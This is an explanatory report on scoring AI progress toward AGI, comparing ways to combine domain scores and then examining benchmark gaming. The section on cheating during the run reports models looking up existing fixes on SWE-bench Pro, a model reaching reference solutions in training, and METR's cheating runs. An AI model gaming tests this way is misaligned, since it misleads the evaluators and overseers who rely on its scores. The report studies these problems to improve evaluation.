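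His example weights run from 14 per cent for reasoning down to 6 per cent for speed. They raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 per cent. This is awkward for his argument, because memory storage has a weight of only 7 per cent, so GPT-5 loses 7 points instead of 10 for being unable to form new memories. Human test scores are a poor guide to how much memory storage should count, because nearly everyone who takes the tests can form new memories.

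Changing the weights would not solve the problem. In any weighted average, a zero in one domain lowers the maximum possible score by exactly that domain's weight. An otherwise perfect system that could not store memories would score below 50 per cent only if memory storage had more than half the total weight, and the score would then mostly measure memory.

Reynolds also suggests comparing the two totals. He treats a difference of more than 10 points as a sign of an uneven profile, and a difference of less than 5 as a sign that equal weighting did no harm. GPT-5's totals differ by about 7 points, which is too little to count as uneven, although its domain scores run from 0 to 100. A broader check is to calculate the range of totals that reasonable weights would give. If each domain's weight can be between 5 and 15 per cent, GPT-5's total can be anything from 43.5 to 70.5.

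The combined score also depends on how testers divide the domains. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory behind the ten domains arose independently of AI, while the weights were chosen later for AI. The division into ten was partly a choice too. Reynolds notes that the theory treats long-term storage and retrieval, two of the ten domains, as one broad ability. If a tester merges them and gives the resulting nine domains equal weight, GPT-5 scores 61 per cent.

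Tests within the domains have unequal weights. Planning and pointer fluency each count for 1 per cent of the AGI Score, though few people would call them equally important to general intelligence. The example task for pointer fluency is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

Reynolds also objects that a single testing session can't show whether an ability lasts. He would teach a system new items, test it immediately, and then test it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without tools. His durable learning index is the average share of the first score that the system keeps across the three later tests. If a system scores 80 per cent at first and then 60, 40 and 20, it keeps 75, 50 and 25 per cent of its first score, so its index is 0.5.

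Two further indices measure whether the profile keeps its shape when conditions change and whether the system corrects its mistakes over repeated attempts. Reynolds combines the three indices by taking the cube root of their product instead of their average. He reasons that strength in two of them can't fully offset the lack of lasting learning. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 therefore gets 0.55 instead of 0.67.

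### Penalising uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applies the same reasoning to the ten domains. He uses the generalized mean, a family of averages in which one number, *p*, sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For *n* scores from *s*₁ to *sₙ*,

Mₚ = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *sₙ*ᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary (arithmetic) mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of the scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50, 30, 18 and 10 on these four measures, while a system that scores 50 in both gets 50 on all four.

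A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other nine scores are, and leaves the harmonic mean undefined. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, or floor. The next table shows both models' results recomputed from the ten domain scores, first with his floor of one millionth (on a scale where full marks are 1) and then with a floor of 1 per cent.

| Rule | Replacement for zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
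|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | None | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | One millionth | 0.2% | 15% |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 9% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | One millionth | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Harmonic mean | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Minimum | None | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5's geometric mean is 15 or 39 per cent depending on the floor used to replace zero scores, which is not based on GPT-5's performance. Fourati reports 16 per cent because he started from a total of 58 instead of 57. His formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and if he had used his floor on that scale, the result would have been about 10. The floor also changes the ratio between the models. GPT-5 scores about four times as much as GPT-4 with the higher floor and more than 60 times as much with the lower one.

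No experiment could justify a floor of one millionth. A system that fails all 30 questions on a memory test might still have a true success rate of up to about 12 per cent. If GPT-5's memory score were 12 per cent, its geometric mean would be 49 per cent. The formula would give such a system a very different overall score from one with no memory, even though the test can't distinguish them.

Fourati also calculates the scores of a future model that raises memory storage from 0 to 30 per cent and improves at nothing else. The arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, while the geometric mean would rise from 15 to 54 per cent. He takes this as a sign that fixing the weakest ability can greatly improve the balance of the whole. But 24 of the 39 points gained in the geometric mean would come from raising memory from 0 to 1 per cent, when the system could recall only one item in a hundred and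 would still be useless to anyone who relied on it.

Merging long-term storage and retrieval into one domain has almost the same effect. GPT-5 then scores 20 per cent for long-term memory, which leaves no zeros and brings the geometric mean of the nine domains to 54 per cent, although the model's memory has not improved. Agreement on the list of domains therefore matters even more for a geometric mean than for an arithmetic one.

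Fourati's main measure averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, so there is no need to choose one. By his calculation, GPT-4 scores 7 per cent and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent. Averaging reduces the problem with the floor but doesn't remove it, since a floor of 1 per cent would raise GPT-5's score to about 36 per cent.

In an appendix he applies geometric means within each domain and concludes that the original domain scores may be inflated. GPT-4 got full marks for common sense, science, social science and history, and none for culture. Its general knowledge score falls from 80 to 6 per cent under this rule, which is plainly too low because a model can answer questions about chemistry despite a gap in culture.

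The generalized mean is more useful for comparing profiles than for producing a final score. If two systems have the same arithmetic mean and no zeros, the one with the higher geometric mean usually has more even abilities. Fourati says that no single number, including his own, can fully capture general intelligence, and he recommends looking at the whole curve of results as *p* changes.

### Agreement with ARC-AGI-2

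Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with outside benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18 per cent and GPT-5 on its high setting about 10. Both scores are closer to the 24 per cent his measure gives GPT-5 than to the average of 58. For GPT-4 he uses another benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, on which it scored about 6 per cent, close to the 7 per cent his measure gives it.

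That is one comparison for each model, on different benchmarks. Percentages on unrelated scales can be close by accident, and easier puzzles would have raised GPT-5's score without changing its abilities. A proper check would test whether the measure and the benchmark rank many models in the same order.

Later results make the agreement look like a coincidence of timing. *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had scored 85.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 by April 2026. To score 85 per cent on Fourati's measure, it would need an arithmetic mean of at least 85 and no severe weakness. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero for memory storage gets only about 38 per cent with his floor. The two measures could agree only if GPT-5.5 had gained long-term memory and become strong in nearly every other domain. Nobody can rule that out without its ten domain scores,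 but it is far more likely that the model just got better at the puzzles.

The conclusion also depends on the choice of benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent on the hidden games of the newer benchmark. Fourati could have concluded that the right measure was one that gives GPT-5.5 a high score or one that gives it almost nothing, depending on which ARC benchmark he picked.

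### Levels and gates

Another approach is to sort systems into levels with minimum requirements. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out the best-known version, in which an "emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison group for each task is people with the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of people fluent in English.

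Morris and colleagues give a general system the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, they judged the leading language models competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated the models as emerging AGI overall.

Morris and colleagues expected "most" tasks to mean a very high share, but probably below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent even though they are also inconsistent. They left the exact figure to future research, as well as whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

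Both decisions affect how a system with amnesia is rated. Suppose competence requires reaching the 50th percentile on 90 per cent of tasks, and 8 per cent of the tasks test memory. A system that fails all the memory tasks can still be rated a competent AGI. Making memory compulsory would prevent this. Morris and colleagues also want a model's documentation to describe its mixture of levels, which would at least make the gap visible.

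Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, makes every family of abilities compulsory. To reach a level, a system must pass a threshold, or gate, in each family, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction:

*F* ≥ θ, for every family

where *F* is the system's lowest score on any set of tests in the family, and θ is the threshold for that family at that level. It must also stay above the gates when testers change the tests and conditions within set limits. Chojecki treats the list of family scores as the primary result and a single total as optional. The proposal is purely theoretical, with no threshold values and no data from real systems.

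Gates stop a high average from hiding a failure, but they are very sensitive to bad tests. If one memory test has a wrong answer key, every system may stay below the gate until someone corrects the key. Ordinary measurement error can also cause false failures. Suppose all ten gates are at 60, a system's true score is 65 in every family, and each measured score has a standard error of 5. If the errors are independent, the system passes all ten gates only about 18 per cent of the time. Testers can reduce this problem by using more items, or by failing a system only when its whole margin of error lies below the gate.

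### Two systems under each rule

Suppose two systems take tests of five abilities, scored as percentiles of a human sample. One tester requires the same minimum score for every ability. Another, who wants an assistant for technical research, sets higher minimums for reasoning and memory and a lower one for social skill.

| Ability | System A | System B | Same gate for all | Research gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
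| Language | 95 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Reasoning | 90 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Perception | 80 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Memory | 60 | 45 | 40 | 60 |
| Social skill | 25 | 55 | 40 | 20 |

System A has the higher average (70 to 50), but System B has the higher minimum (45 to 25). If every ability has the same gate, only System B passes, because System A fails on social skill. With the research gates, only System A passes. Under a rule like that of Morris and colleagues, the systems tie, because each reaches the 50th percentile in four of the five abilities. Both are "competent" if "most" means three-quarters of the abilities, but neither is if it means nine-tenths.

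These results are all valid because the best system depends on its use. A laboratory that wants help with proofs should prefer System A, while a care home that wants conversation for its residents might be better off with System B. The gates still require a choice, now of thresholds instead of weights, but thresholds at least make it easier to see how high each ability must score.

### What each rule assumes

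Averaging scores lets a point gained on one test make up for a point lost on any other. Weights change how many points are needed, but high scores elsewhere can still offset any weakness. This is reasonable when a system can choose its work. For example, a translation service that handles French perfectly and German badly can take more French jobs.

With a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another. Raising memory from 2 to 4 per cent therefore counts as much as raising it from 40 to 80, which is hard to defend for most purposes. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores even more. The minimum counts only the weakest ability, so a developer who improves the other nine gets no credit. That suits a job such as making coffee in a stranger's house, where the robot needs every ability on every visit, but it would be a discouraging way to track ten years of research.

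With gates, a system that falls short in any family is denied the level, and scoring above the threshold earns no extra credit. A system that only just passes all ten families gets the same level as one that is far ahead in nine and only just passes the tenth. The "most tasks" rule allows a fixed share of failures, whether they are scattered or concentrated in one area.

The right assumption depends partly on what the system will do and partly on how abilities combine. In the toy model with ten components, the average and the product gave very different results, and no experiment has yet settled how abilities combine. All the rules also depend on the tests they summarise. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that breadth in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues means covering ten domains, and does not include applying an ability in unfamiliar conditions. A system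 could therefore get full marks under every formula and still fail when conditions are unfamiliar.

### When to leave out the total

A total score is useful for tracking successive versions of a system as long as the tests and the rule for combining them stay the same, but many published indices change them. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages ten benchmarks. Its publisher had replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered with less familiar ones. If a model scored 90 per cent on the three old tests and 30 per cent on the new ones, its average would fall by 18 points even though the model hadn't changed. Replacing easy tests is sensible, but comparing scores across versions of the index requires rescoring the old models on the new tests.

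A total is also harmless when one system is ahead in every competency, since no choice of weights can then change the order.

It is better to report a profile without a total when different reasonable weights or rules would change the order of the systems, as with System A and System B. The total should also be left out when one score is zero or close to it, because the result then depends mainly on how the formula treats zeros, and when testers have not measured a competency, because any total has to assign the missing score a value. Developers rarely need a total, because they can work on a specific weakness, such as a zero for memory storage, but a total of 57 per cent doesn't identify what to improve.

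Someone who still has to publish one number can choose the rule for combining the scores before seeing any results and print the lowest score beside the combined one. For GPT-5 that would be "57 per cent on average; lowest domain, long-term memory storage, 0 per cent". This fits in a headline or a table cell and makes readers much less likely to conclude that the model is about half as capable as a person.

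## Keeping the tests from being gamed

Reporting the lowest score beside the average helps little if the scores are inflated. Gaming a test means raising the score without raising the ability the test is meant to measure. It can be unintentional. A developer who trains a model on a large part of the web may include the test questions by accident, and a faulty marking program may accept wrong answers from every system.

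| How the score rises | Usual sign |
|---|---|
| Developers write a special-purpose program for each task and a switch that chooses between them | The system fails on a task slightly outside the list and recovers only after someone adds another program |
| The training data contain the test items or close copies | The system does worse on new items of the same difficulty, or can recite an item from its reference number |
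| The marking is faulty | Experts who reread the answers disagree with the marks, or systems solve tasks that should be impossible |
| The system cheats during the run | The score jumps on one test but not on similar ones, and the record of the run shows no real attempt at the problem |
| The developer publishes only the best results | Tests, settings or runs that one would expect to see are missing |

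### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software faults. A system gets a program's code and a description of the fault, and writes a repair, called a patch. Hidden tests from the original fix then check the patch. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8 per cent they checked for functions that the task description had not mentioned.

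That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the full set. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement. The true maximum may have been lower, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option with a specific name that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added an option with that name, so the release notes were probably in its training data. A test this strict rewards remembering the original fix and fails a good programmer who finds a different one.

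OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their original repairs, so they had clearly seen some of the benchmark. Google's model did this for one task when given only its reference number. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could recite, so the size of the effect on their scores is unknown.

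OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of the tasks broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 34.1 per cent broken.

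If the engineers were right, only 65.9 per cent of the tasks were sound, so at least 14 points of the 80.3 came from broken ones. Tests that accepted incomplete repairs were the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks, so they explain at most 9.4 of those points. Models must have earned the other five or so by meeting unstated or misleading requirements, whether they guessed well, remembered the answer or looked it up.

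OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them, but others have reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that benchmark "Flawed". *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole Pro set, which found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable.

### Correct answers marked wrong, and the reverse

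*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) is an outside check of every task in Verified and every public task in Pro. Two language models read each task's description and tests and judged whether some reasonable repair would fail the tests. One task is to stop a date form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. Its hidden test passes only if the program returns exactly "0-0-0". A repair that returns what the user typed, as the form already does with other invalid dates, also stops the crash but fails the test.

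Aggarwal and Hu counted a task as too strict only if both models flagged it. On 206 tasks already classified using earlier evidence, this method caught 89 per cent of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones. It flagged 23 per cent of the tasks in Verified and 35 per cent of those in Pro. The 30 best submissions to the Verified leaderboard solved, on average, 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the rest.

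Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests, and they re-marked 2,186 patches that had failed. Of those patches, 61 per cent now passed, which would raise the score of each of the 30 submissions by about 7 to 12 percentage points. That probably overstates how many patches were correct, because when they made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of failed patches also passed.

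Weak tests also inflate scores on the same leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an attempt to write stronger tests for Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original ones. The leading system's score fell by about 17 points, from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, which moved it from first place to fifth. Repairing the overly strict tests would instead raise its published score by at least 7 points.

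People find more false passes when they look harder. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an earlier set of extra tests showed that systems could pass 5.3 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks without fixing the fault, which inflated their results by only 2.3 per cent. The problem was much worse on the original SWE-bench. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which one system's success rate fell from about 12.5 to 4 per cent after researchers removed tasks with leaked solutions or weak tests.

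Language models could mark the patches instead, but *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that three model judges accepted failed patches more often when the patches came from stronger systems. The judges marked patches from 35 coding systems on 250 tasks, and the correlation averaged 0.82 when systems were compared on the same tasks. Stronger systems may write more convincing wrong answers, or the tests may have rejected some correct patches, as Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest. Somebody would have to reread the disputed patches to find out.

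### Close copies of the test in the training data

Developers usually search their training data for test items and remove exact matches. This search misses reworded copies. For example, a Python exercise may ask for a function that flattens a nested list, and a tutorial in the training data may teach the same function under another name.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such copies in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. The search covered a 1 per cent sample of the data from the first training stage and all the data from the later stages. It found at least one close copy for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a set of harder programming puzzles. None of the standard filters tested would have removed more than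 6.5 per cent of the copies.

To measure the effect, the researchers split the 250 problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, in half. They wrote four altered versions of each problem in the first half and mixed these 500 versions into 10,000 training examples, a proportion that matched their estimate of how often such copies occur naturally. The mixture contained no copies of problems from the second half, but three small models trained on it scored about 10 to 11 points higher on that half than the same models trained on clean data.

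This weakens the common safeguard of publishing part of a benchmark and keeping the rest secret. If thousands of imitations of the public items appear online, a model can learn their style and usual tricks and do better on the secret items too. In a related experiment with more copies, Olmo's accuracy on MuSR rose from 66 to about 86 per cent, while its score on another set of mystery puzzles stayed near 28 per cent. But guessing gives about 24 per cent on those puzzles, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

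Such gains can include real improvement in the skill being tested. Training on altered MBPP exercises also raised Olmo's score on a different programming benchmark from 55 to 67 per cent, so the model seems to have learned some general programming as well as patterns specific to MBPP.

When a model's training data is secret, testers have to look for indirect signs that it has seen the test. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a method of hiding one answer option in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. Leading commercial models restored missing options from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, far more often than they would by chance. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that memorised mathematics solutions are fragile, and that changing how randomly a model picks its words helps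 to expose them. That study covered only very small models, with up to 344 million parameters. It also found that more training on fresh material dilutes the memorised answers, so a score can fall because the model relies less on memorisation.

### Cheating during the run

A system whose training data contains no test answers can still look them up during the test. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit by the coding software company Cursor, which found that in 63 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. The score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the answers. Cursor sells its own models and used an AI agent to classify the runs, so the exact percentage needs an outside check. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*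 reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions.

An unexplained jump in a test score is often the first sign of gaming. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, published by the developer Poolside, describes a model in training that improved by 20 per cent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. Its other test results had not changed. Staff suspected cheating and found that the model had been able to reach the reference solutions.

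Testers also have to decide how to count runs in which the model cheats. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. The model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs.

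| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the tester excludes the four tasks it cheated on, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success.

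If cheating counts as success, the test measures how well the model gets a high mark, which is the wrong thing to measure. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this can understate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes the tasks on which the model cheats most. When METR did this, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval grew to more than five years of full-time work.

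The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester should also say plainly what is forbidden. METR relied on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can mislead people with genuine results by publishing only the best ones. If a system has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its average score will be 50 per cent, but the best of ten runs will be about 58. The developer can also choose among tests. A new version that is no better than the old one will come out ahead on about ten benchmarks out of 20 by luck, and the developer can report only those ten.

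A company can also choose which test settings to report, as with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, and how to treat cheating. METR's figure was 270 hours or 11.3 hours depending on how cheating was treated, so a company could have quoted the higher number to impress investors or the lower one to reassure a regulator.

Selective reporting is hard for outsiders to measure because they can't count the results a company doesn't publish. They can, however, check whether a benchmark that appeared in three announcements in a row is missing from the next. Dropping a benchmark can be legitimate, as when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and published its reasons, with enough examples for others to test them. A developer can remove most suspicion by naming the tests, settings and number of runs in advance and then publishing all the results.

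### Secret, fresh and reworded items

Burnell and colleagues want private test sets for each of their ten faculties, since a system that has seen the solutions, or even the strategies, may do well without general intelligence. But keeping a test secret also makes faulty marking harder to find. People found the faults in SWE-bench because anyone could read the tasks. A secret test with the same faults might have produced wrong scores for years. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers. One compromise is to retire and publish part of the set each year, so that outsiders can use it to judge the quality of the rest.

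Test designers can replace old items before developers have time to train on them. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that are continually refreshed or that draw their questions at random from a growing pool. Task families make this easier, since a program can produce a thousand variants of a story about hidden balls. But a model can learn the family, as the MuSR experiment shows. Each new set also needs a new human baseline, because if its items happen to be easier, all systems will seem to have improved.

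Rewording existing items takes less work than writing new ones. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had a model rewrite school science questions from two sets and gave both versions to two fairly small models. Accuracy fell on the rewritten questions, which suggests that part of the original score depended on familiar wording.

A drop like this doesn't prove memorisation, because the rewritten questions may be less clear. The tester can check by rewriting some newly written questions in the same way. If accuracy falls from 90 to 80 per cent on the old questions and from 85 to 83 on the new ones, rewording accounts for about two of the ten points lost on the old questions, and something else must explain the other eight. Rewording also can't detect a model that has learned the underlying solution from many differently worded copies.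 To detect this, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. If a new version gains ten points on the first benchmark and nothing on the second, it has probably learned the first one.

### What outside audits cost

OpenAI's review of 138 Verified tasks required at least 828 judgements by experienced engineers. Its review of Pro required about 1,430, because five engineers looked at each of the 286 tasks an automatic filter had flagged. Few universities could pay for that. Aggarwal and Hu's method needs two model calls per task, or 1,462 for all the public tasks in Pro, and is probably good enough to decide which tasks people should read. However, it checks only for tests that are too strict, and its judges are models from companies whose products compete on the benchmark.

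Auditing a new model takes cooperation from its developer, which can limit the auditor's freedom to publish. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR writes that it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result. It also warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In exchange, METR got to see the model's unedited reasoning, which is very useful for detecting cheating.

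### A judge who invents the task

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposed a test without a fixed set of items. In his Turing-AGI test, the candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, works on a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs several days of work that neither candidate knows about beforehand. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator, then take calls while getting feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person.

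Ng objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers know the test set and end up adjusting their models to it, at least indirectly. He also thinks that any fixed set covers only a small part of intelligence. He wants to let the judge ask anything, as in Turing's original test, but prefers to test for useful work rather than deception. He notes that imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges in the Loebner contests.

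A bundle of special-purpose programs would struggle with this test, and so would a model that had memorised old exam questions. But if ten judges each set three days of work for one AI and one person, the testing adds up to 60 days. Even then, if the AI matches the person on seven of the ten jobs, its true success rate on such jobs could be anywhere from 35 to 93 per cent. McPherson objects more generally that human judges are costly, slow and subjective, and make a test hard to repeat.

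These tests are especially hard to repeat. If a second laboratory gives the same call-centre job to another AI, the task is no longer secret, and if it invents a new one, the two results aren't comparable. The judge could test all the systems in the same week, which would give a fair ranking for that week, and then publish the task and the recordings so that outsiders could dispute the marks.

Ng's test also checks for the end goal of human-level AGI, and he would welcome a contest in which every AI failed, because that result would deflate exaggerated claims. The test would measure partial progress better if judges chose jobs that require different competencies and scored learning, memory and dealing with callers separately.

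### Counting what a system knew beforehand

Another defence is to make candidates learn the rules during the test, as the games in ARC-AGI-3 do. A developer can't write a program in advance for a card game the examiner has just invented. But the examiner has to invent a new game for every round and find people to play it. Such a test also measures little of what a candidate already knows, and knowledge is part of human intelligence.

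The theory behind such tests comes from François Chollet, who created the original ARC puzzles. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. Skill alone is a poor measure because developers can give a system enough built-in knowledge or practice to make it very good at any number of tasks, and it can still be unable to handle a new one.

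In simplified form, Chollet's measure is the average over all the tasks of

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is the level the system reaches. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system practised. It is zero if the practised solution works unchanged, and high if practice helps little. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant information it gets from practice.

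Suppose two systems learn the invented card game and both end up winning 80 per cent of the time. System A started with 10 per cent of what a good player needs to know, picked up another 30 per cent from the games it played, and worked out the remaining 60 per cent for itself. System B started with 90 per cent, because its developers had built in strategies for hundreds of similar games, and picked up the last 10 per cent from playing, so it had nothing left to work out. If the generalization difficulty is the same for both, A's result is 2.5 times as high (1/0.4 against 1/1.0).

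*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) concludes that general intelligence, on this definition, is a matter of degree. That makes the definition attractive for measuring partial progress.

The terms are hard to calculate because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that does a given job, and no general method exists for finding that program. Estimates could replace exact values, but outsiders can't estimate the prior knowledge of most commercial models because the companies don't disclose the training data. Suppose a model picks up 10 per cent of the solution during the test, and outsiders know only that it had between 5 and 80 per cent beforehand. The highest possible result is then six times the lowest. Even for Olmo, whose training data is public, Spiesberger and colleagues had the resources to search only a small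 sample of the largest part of the data.

In practice, designers control these terms without calculating them. McPherson points out that the designers of the original ARC puzzles stated what prior knowledge the puzzles assume, which is limited to what people are born with or learn very early. A tester can then count how many moves or examples each candidate needs. This works well for people, but if a developer has trained a model on ten thousand invented puzzles of the same type, the count leaves out all that practice.

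Some people also doubt that intelligence should be defined as efficient learning. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, one speaker thinks it unlikely that this covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. A patient choosing a surgeon cares about skill, however many years it took to acquire. It makes sense for a measure of progress towards human-level AGI to report both how well a system does and how much help it had.

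### When a bundle of programs is broad enough

Adams and colleagues used the term "big switch statement" for a collection of narrow programs with a switch to choose between them. The name comes from a programming command that picks one of many pieces of code to run. Such a system would score very low on Chollet's measure because its developers supplied almost the whole solution beforehand.

Their reply, that many competencies require even the separate programs to learn, holds only if developers don't know the tasks in advance. Developers who know which board games the examiners use can build in the finished skill and fake the learning, as Goertzel feared with learning histories. If the examiners invent the game, developers have to write a program that learns games.

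A team could write a separate program for each competency, such as one that learns words and one that learns routes, and add a switch to choose among them. The bundle could still fail on a task that needs several competencies at once, such as learning a game from a person who explains it in unfamiliar slang while leading the way to another room. With 14 competency areas, there are 91 possible pairs and 364 possible groups of three, and no team would write a separate program for each group in each situation. Instead, the programs would have to share what they learned, and the switch would have to choose among them in situations it was not programmed for, a task that requires much of what people call intelligence.

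So it is doubtful that a broad enough bundle differs from general intelligence at all. Adams and colleagues did not rule out that human intelligence is such a bundle, though they didn't want to encourage people to build one. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a modern version of this doubt, in which a model trained on every common task may be just as useful in practice as one that generalizes to unfamiliar tasks. They consider this fair, but add that anyone who takes this view should say so openly, and that filling in between known examples may still not be the same as generalizing.

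A year-long test could show whether a system can handle new kinds of tasks or is only a collection of narrow programs. Every month, an examiner would give the system a new kind of task, with the developers locked out, as the roadmap's rule against reprogramming requires. If the system fails each new task until the developers are let back in, it is a collection of narrow programs, no matter how many things it can do. If it keeps up about as well as a person would, its internal construction no longer matters in judging whether it has reached the human level.

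### Checking a reported score

Someone who has to judge a reported score can ask the following questions.

1. When did the testers write the items, and had the model's training ended by then?
2. Does the score hold up on reworded items, and did the model improve on a related test too?
3. Has anyone outside the company reread a sample of the answers, both those marked wrong and those marked correct?
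4. Could the system reach the answers or the marking program during the run, and did anyone read the records?
5. What did the testers do with runs in which the system cheated, and what would the score be under the other rules?
6. How many runs, settings and tests did the developer try, and did it choose them before seeing the results?
7. Did the people in the human baseline have the same tools and a comparable amount of practice?
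8. How does the system do on a task just outside the published list, without any help from its developers?
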